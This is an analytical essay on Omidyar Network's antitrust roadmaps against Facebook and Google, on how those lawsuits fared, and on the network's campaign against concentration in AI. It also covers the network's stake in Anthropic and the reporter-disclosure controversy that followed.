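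Google could therefore act for the seller and the buyer and run the auction between them, while also selling space on YouTube in competition with the publishers it served. Scott Morton and Dinielli argued that Google had built this position partly by buying independent companies, and then used it to shut out competitors. They concluded that advertisers paid too much and publishers received too little. Dinielli cited the paper in Senate testimony and added that advertisers would pass higher costs on to shoppers. This case was more conventional than the one against Facebook because the customers were businesses that paid money.

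The last paper, Omidyar Network's *Roadmap for a monopolization case against Google regarding the search market* (2020), examined how Google came to handle 3.5 billion searches a day and whether it broke the law in doing so. The Disruptive Competition Project's *A Review of the New Omidyar Paper Against Google Search* objected that the paper listed familiar complaints without identifying which conduct caused which harm, and that it treated ordinary growth as an offence.

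### Why the case against Meta failed

The FTC and more than 40 state attorneys general sued Facebook on 9 December 2020, accusing it of buying or killing off rivals. Omidyar Network's *FTC v Facebook* (2020) pointed out the same day that the suits followed the organisation's own roadmap paper and made a similar argument about acquisitions. But the FTC's market, "personal social networking", consisted of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small network called MeWe, whereas the roadmap had also counted WhatsApp. Omidyar Network's statement also listed Facebook's deception about data among the "other concerns" that still needed attention.

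The court dismissed the FTC's first complaint against Meta but let the agency amend it, and in January 2022 allowed the amended complaint to proceed, as Conlow (2023) recounts in *Feeding the Beast*. Judge James Boasberg warned then that the FTC "may well face a tall task down the road", according to JD Supra's *Federal Court Doesn’t “Like” FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist*. He heard six weeks of evidence in the spring of 2025 and ruled for Meta on 18 November.

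According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, Boasberg required the FTC to prove that Meta holds a monopoly now, regardless of its power when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp. Recent changes in the apps were therefore decisive. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, he wrote that separate markets for social networking and social media might once have made sense, but "that wall has since broken down".

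Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* quotes the judge's finding that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had "evolved to have nearly identical" features, and that users treated TikTok and YouTube as alternatives to Meta's apps. Short videos recommended by AI systems, mostly from strangers, had replaced posts from friends. The judge included TikTok and YouTube in the market and concluded that Meta no longer had a monopoly.

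The judgment rejects the roadmap's market definition for 2025 but not necessarily for 2020. Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly* quotes Boasberg's remark that the apps "may have been a market unto themselves" when the FTC sued. Scott Morton and Dinielli had themselves stressed the "plasticity" of digital products, by which a game or messaging app can turn into a social network. They used the idea to explain why Facebook feared small companies, but it also meant that Facebook could become more like TikTok.

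The FTC has appealed. Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's feed and 5 percent of Instagram's (MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026)). Meta treats this as proof that its business has changed. But Meta decides what its feeds show, so the figures don't show how much users want to see friends' posts or where else they could see them. In October 2026 the FTC asked the court to reinstate the suit (MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026)).

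### Google's two defeats and the effect of AI

The government did better against Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, mainly by paying Apple and other companies to make it the default search engine. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had also illegally monopolized publisher ad servers and advertising exchanges, two of the three stages in the roadmap. She rejected a claim about tools for advertisers.

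Hendrix (2026) notes in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* that neither judge broke up Google. In his remedies opinion of September 2025, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He instead banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors.

Chatbots had become popular since the case began, which gave Mehta a reason to be cautious about a break-up. He thought their well-funded developers had a better chance of challenging Google than traditional search engines had had for years. But he also saw that Google could use the same kind of contract to dominate AI assistants, so he extended the ban to its Gemini app.

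Competition from AI is a better reason for courts to show restraint in search than in advertising technology. A chatbot can answer a question that someone would otherwise have asked Google, but it doesn't give a newspaper another exchange on which to sell its advertising space. In the advertising case, the court did not break up Google's business and put it under a monitor's oversight instead.

Barry Lynn, who runs the network's grantee Open Markets Institute, told Hendrix that both remedy decisions were "cowardice", but he called the findings against Google a huge victory. Mihir Kshirsagar, a former antitrust lawyer at Princeton, put more of the blame on the government. Google had argued that separating its advertising systems was nearly impossible, and he thought the enforcers lacked the engineering evidence to answer it. He added that if Google's AI is as good at rewriting code as the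 company advertises, the work should not take so long. Lynn agreed that the Justice Department had explained this badly.

Kshirsagar's criticism is more useful, because a judge who doubts that a break-up will work has good reason not to order one. The criticism also applies to the Facebook roadmap, which has 36 pages on liability and almost nothing on remedies. The search case is also unresolved. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

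### Did the papers influence the suits?

Federal and state officials were already investigating Facebook and Google when the papers appeared. A footnote on the first page of the Facebook paper cites reports from August 2019 that the FTC was examining Facebook's acquisitions, and from October 2019 that 46 attorneys general had joined an investigation led by New York. In May 2020, PYMNTS reported that federal and state officials were likely to sue Google later that year.

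According to *From "Roadshow" to Expert Witness*, Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes and the law professors Tim Wu and Scott Hemphill had already presented a case against Facebook to federal and state enforcers in 2019. Hemphill later testified as the FTC's economist, a much more direct connection to the suit than any known for the roadmap.

The network wanted to influence officials. It called on the Justice Department to speed up its investigation of Google, and Deb and Rossi urged agencies to adopt the Facebook paper's view of the company. Public Knowledge sent letters recommending the paper to the FTC, the Justice Department, the House Judiciary Committee and state attorneys general. Because Public Knowledge had helped with the paper and received money from the network, its letters are not independent evidence that the paper persuaded anyone.

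A simpler explanation for the similarities between the papers and the complaints is that the Vine emails were already public and that Scott Morton and Dinielli had learned antitrust enforcement in the department that sued Google. Gilad Edelman wrote in Wired that the Google advertising paper was unconnected to any official investigation but was the best available window into how enforcers might be thinking.

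The papers may still have helped by arranging scattered British evidence as an American lawsuit that journalists and legislators could follow. Facebook's support for a rebuttal suggests that it took the argument seriously. Showing that the papers changed the suits would require internal memos or testimony in which enforcers credit the papers with a claim or evidence.

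## The case against control of AI by a few firms, and the network's shares in Anthropic

Omidyar Network has extended the argument of *Unchecked Power* to AI, saying that a handful of companies should not decide how the technology develops. It wants antitrust enforcement, public computing power, open-source software, a say for workers and binding rules. Since March 2024 it has owned shares in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and one of the companies these measures would restrain.

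### The position since 2023

Omidyar Network set out its view of generative AI, which produces text, images and code, in *Bending Generative AI's Trajectory Toward a Responsible Technology Future* in 2023. It wrote that power over technology should not rest with a few, "whether corporations, governments, or the wealthy". This principle rules out nationalising the AI companies, which would only replace one small group of decision-makers with another.

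The network had consulted hundreds of AI executives, investors, legislators, researchers and activists. It listed dangers ranging from biased automated decisions to bioweapons, and wrote that by most accounts only two or three years remained before AI became too sophisticated and too deeply embedded to audit. That period has now passed, and *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes American and European authorities still investigating the risk of monopolization in key parts of the industry.

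By 2025 Omidyar Network had asked federal and state leaders to curb big tech, widen access to essential AI resources, create public options, invest in research and infrastructure, and protect people online and at work.

Michele Jawando put the position more personally in early 2026, shortly before she became chief executive. She told the Associated Press that she hated "the fact that most people feel like this technology is happening to them". That week the Trump administration had retaliated against Anthropic for refusing the military unrestricted use of its technology. Jawando said the trouble was that "we don't have a public governance framework", and did not present the dispute as a contest between one responsible company and its irresponsible rivals. She has a point, because a limit that exists only in one company's contracts lasts until the company gives way or the customer finds another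 supplier.

The network has put together a $30 million generative AI portfolio in recent years, according to AP. Jawando also co-chairs Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations jointly putting $500 million behind AI in the public interest. Kubzansky credited Jawando with bringing in foundations that had done less on AI, such as Doris Duke and Lumina. Both sums are far smaller than the $141 billion that Anthropic alone has raised, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Philanthropy on this scale can pay for advocates and researchers, but it cannot build a rival to the leading labs.

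### How the existing giants could dominate AI

In a statement on Omidyar Network's policy page, the AI Now Institute, a research group the network funds, warns of a "seamless transition of Big Tech from surveillance monopolies to AI monopolies". Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which most developers rent from a cloud computing company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest clouds and also sell their own AI, so a startup often pays a competitor for its most important supply.

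The same companies invest in the startups. By early 2024 Amazon had paid $4 billion for its stake in Anthropic and Google had invested at least $2.5 billion, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*, while Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI. Much of the money a cloud company invests can return to it as payment for computing, and the company profits even if the startup's model beats its own. But an investment does not necessarily bring control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". Any influence those partners have over Anthropic therefore comes mostly from supply contracts.

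A financial crash could make the dominant AI firms more powerful. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares the danger to the railroad busts and warns that dominant firms could absorb failing rivals unless regulators act first. A cloud company with other sources of income can survive several bad years, but a startup that has promised to buy billions of dollars of computing may not.

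The Open Markets Institute's November report on AI agents, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026), takes personal agents as its example, where data and distribution matter most. A personal agent acts for its user, for instance by comparing insurance plans or booking a restaurant. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, an article on the report's findings, Colville (2026) explains that all the major AI companies have released one for ordinary consumers since mid-2026. The companies hope that people will eventually use a single assistant instead of dozens of apps and websites.

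Google, Meta and Microsoft can offer an agent to people who already use their products. Colville's survey of those products lists 29 for Google, including Android, Chrome, Gmail and Maps, and 18 for Microsoft. Many of them steer users towards the owner's other services, and the owner's assistant can draw on them. An agent that can already read someone's email and calendar is more useful at first than an independent one that still needs permission to access them. After a year it has learned the user's habits, which a replacement would have to learn from scratch.

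Suppose such a user asks for running shoes. The agent's owner could charge the shop a commission, recommend whichever brand paid for priority, or use the user's data to estimate how much he will pay and help set the price accordingly. The owner would have to be careful if the user could easily switch agents, but a locked-in user has little recourse. Colville extends the argument to news and public services, where control over what the agent shows or does gives its owner political power.

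This is a forecast about a market that is only months old. Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026) reports that the French competition authority warned in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held more than 84 percent of the AI agent sector. Of the three, only Google is an old platform company. OpenAI and Anthropic reached this position without an established search engine, phone operating system or online shop. Open Markets may be right about concentration but wrong about the "same gatekeepers", although distribution should matter more as agents spread from experts to people who use whatever came with their phone.

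### What each remedy would change

Antitrust enforcement could open up the bottlenecks. The ban on exclusive contracts in the Google search case, which covers Gemini, already does this to a small extent for distribution. The Open Markets Institute would go further and change ownership. Its *Right of Way* (2026) calls for separating Google Maps from Waymo, the driverless taxi company that shares a parent with Google. Separation is attractive because a company with both a leading map and a fleet of taxis has a reason to favour its own cars, and a court order against favouritism is hard to police.

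Public AI infrastructure would give researchers, startups and communities another source of computing power and data. A university team training a model on rare diseases could apply for time on a public machine without persuading a cloud company that the work would be profitable. The network argues that publicly owned systems can serve social goals instead of profit. They would not directly reduce the market share of the existing companies.

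*The Corner Newsletter* (2026), published by the network's grantee Open Markets Institute, calls the proposal that government take equity stakes in AI corporations "fundamentally unworkable". One difficulty is that the state would profit from the growth of companies it is also responsible for restraining.

Developers of open-source AI publish software, and sometimes a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), so that others can run and modify it. A hospital with its own copy doesn't have to worry that the supplier will raise the price or withdraw the product. But it still needs chips to run the model, and it may have to rent them from a cloud company, so open source weakens developers' power more than cloud companies'.

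The network's proposals for workers concern how employers use AI, regardless of who makes it. The network supports groups that want limits on automated surveillance and management, and protection for workers' data. One of its partners, the Model Alliance, championed a New York law that requires companies to get fashion workers' consent before creating digital replicas of them, a protection that breaking up an AI company would not have provided.

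Public rules have a similar advantage, since the audits, liability for harm and redress for injured people that the network wants would bind a small company with a dangerous product as well as a large one. Antitrust law alone could produce twenty competing firms that are all careless. President Trump has issued an executive order limiting state rules on AI, but the network told AP it would keep supporting advocates of those rules.

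### Objections

Building advanced AI may require enormous companies. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which no university consortium or medium-sized firm could afford. If courts broke up a leading lab, each part might be too small to train the next model, and foreign competitors might overtake them all.

The network answers that open markets and fair practices encourage innovation and help America keep its lead. That is too general to settle the matter, because competition might produce many ideas and still leave nobody able to afford the largest training run. Open Markets gives a better reply in its work on agents. Training costs explain why few companies can build a leading model, but not why those companies should also own the browser, the phone's operating system and the shop. Regulators could separate some of those businesses, or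 require them to interoperate, without breaking up the laboratory.

Wider access also carries a danger that competition policy usually ignores. Each additional organisation with a model that can help design a pathogen adds to the risk. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. The network's 2023 paper named bioweapons as a danger and also promised support for open-source infrastructure. Its current policy page favours "responsible open-source approaches" without defining "responsible". The network could defend much of its programme by distinguishing between ways of giving access. A public computing centre can vet its users and refuse projects, and publishing tools or datasets is often harmless, so the objection applies mainly to publishing the weights of the most capable models. The network would be more persuasive if it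 said which weights it would support publishing.

Antitrust law may also hinder safety. If the leading labs agreed to delay their next models until they had better tests, the agreement could look like competitors conspiring to restrict output. Yet a lab that slows down alone may lose customers to the others. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

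In 2023 the network wrote of the need for "industrial agreements on norms, codes, and compacts", so it does not oppose all cooperation between companies. Jawando's call for public rules could make some private agreements unnecessary, since a law could require every lab to run the same tests. But a legislature may take years to pass rules that five chief executives could agree on much sooner. A narrow exemption for safety agreements, supervised by a public body, would be quicker, but it would tempt the largest labs to write standards that only they could afford to meet.

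### Buying into Anthropic

In late 2023 Kubzansky learned that Anthropic was raising money. He called a contact there and asked whether the company would like a shareholder who cared about its mission as well as the returns. He was too late for that round, but he soon heard that FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, was selling nearly 30 million Anthropic shares. He immediately called Darren Walker, president of the Ford Foundation, and then nearly a dozen other foundation heads.

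In March 2024 Omidyar Network committed $1.5 million, Ford $5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million, according to ImpactAlpha. Together they bought just under 250,000 Anthropic shares at about $30 each, less than 1 percent of the $884 million sale. Omidyar Network (2024) reported that it bought just under 50,000 of those shares.

Kubzansky said the network had chosen a company known for "transparency, accountability, and safety". The network also liked the constitution that guides Claude, a set of written principles informed by the views of 1,000 Americans and by the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It praised the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose Anthropic's directors, as a buffer against pressure from investors. After what it called governance failures at OpenAI, the network hoped shareholders who shared Anthropic's mission would help protect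 it.

The three foundations obtained no special rights and signed no side letters committing Anthropic to social goals. They hoped instead for regular conversations with the company, though Kubzansky said of the influence the shares would bring, "We're under no illusions." His main request was that workers have "a seat at the table" when employers introduced AI. He also suggested that Anthropic give its customers a guide to good practice.

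A couple of other foundations withdrew because they could not see what good the investment would do, and they asked why such a rich company needed their money. Anthropic received none of the buyers' money, which went to the FTX estate. The purchase therefore did not finance Anthropic's growth, but it also gave the buyers none of the leverage that investors have when a company needs their money.

All three buyers acknowledged the risk of "impact washing", in which a charity's good name makes a company look more virtuous than it is. Each said it would sell if Anthropic failed to live up to its stated values.

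### From $1.5 million to about $50 million

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and reports soon valued the network's stake at more than $55 million. The network's original holding of just under 50,000 shares would have been worth only about $4 million at that price, but Anthropic had split its shares ten for one on 17 September, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026). The split left the network with just under 500,000 shares, which had originally cost about $3 each.

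At $83 each, the network's shares were worth about $41.5 million. They opened on 19 November at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), which made the holding worth roughly $55.7 million and accounts for the published figure. They closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which reduced its value to about $48.5 million. These sums assume that the network has kept all its shares. If so, its $1.5 million investment had grown about 32-fold on paper by the close, and was worth more than the network's foundation paid out in 2024.

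### Do the shares conflict with the argument?

The network argues that power needs checks, not that large companies should disappear, so owning part of an AI company does not contradict its position. In 2023 it openly planned to use investments to influence how AI developed. Anthropic was also a newcomer, so supporting it could be seen as supporting competition against older, larger companies, though Amazon and Google had far larger stakes in it than the network did.

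The network's case against control of AI by a few firms has become harder to make as Anthropic has grown. Anthropic is now one of the three companies in the French authority's warning, and a law that restrained all three might reduce the value of the network's shares, which is a smaller version of the difficulty that arises when governments hold shares in companies.

Anthropic's voting structure is also awkward for the network. Before the offering, the company planned to give its founders a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The trust elects a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. *Unchecked Power* criticised companies that raise money from the public while avoiding shareholder control. The network could argue that an independent trust is a better check than ordinary shareholders,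 but that defence depends on how independent the trust proves to be.

The shares have given the network little power over Anthropic. When Anthropic's shares began trading, the company was worth more than $2 trillion, so the network owned at most about one share in 36,000. A threat to sell would not move the price, and a sale in protest would be less convincing because it would now bring a profit of tens of millions of dollars. On its website the network says it is "helping Anthropic adhere to its social and mission commitments", but it gives no example of a decision that changed as a result.

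There is also no sign that the investment has softened the network's criticism. Jawando called for rules on every company instead of simply praising Anthropic's stand against the government, and Open Markets, one of the network's grantees, has continued to attack concentration in AI. On the evidence so far, owning the shares has neither advanced the network's argument much nor corrupted it. But the shares are now a large financial interest by the network's standards, and it should disclose them whenever it comments on AI policy. It could also commit in advance to spending any gains on grants, which would reduce suspicion without requiring it to sell.

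### The reporter's stipend

A dispute over journalism followed the share offering. In January 2026, Omidyar Network (2026) had named Jasmine Sun, an independent writer on AI and Silicon Valley, one of nine Reporters in Residence. Each would receive a stipend, travel expenses and access to the network's staff and partners for six months, while keeping full editorial control.

In November the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) relayed a complaint from the American website ZeroHedge. The New York Times had published an opinion article by Sun about Anthropic's employees on the day the company set its share price, and ZeroHedge said the article did not mention her earlier funding from an Anthropic shareholder. The network's announcement confirms the residency, but the claim about the missing disclosure comes from ZeroHedge. The network replied that its residents have complete editorial autonomy. ZeroHedge's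 report included no response from the Times, and Ifeng noted that there was no direct evidence that an investor interfered with the article.

The residency should have ended by July, so Sun was probably no longer receiving the stipend when the article appeared. But the article's headline referred to a year of conversations with Anthropic's staff, which suggests that some of the reporting took place during the residency.

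Editorial autonomy is a good answer to a charge of interference, but disclosure also matters because it lets readers judge a connection for themselves. AP disclosed at the end of its article on Jawando that the network helps pay for AP's AI coverage. In its account of the Anthropic purchase, ImpactAlpha disclosed that Omidyar Network and Ford had sponsored some of its projects. The network could ask its residents to do the same in any later work about a company it partly owns, without gaining any say over what they write.
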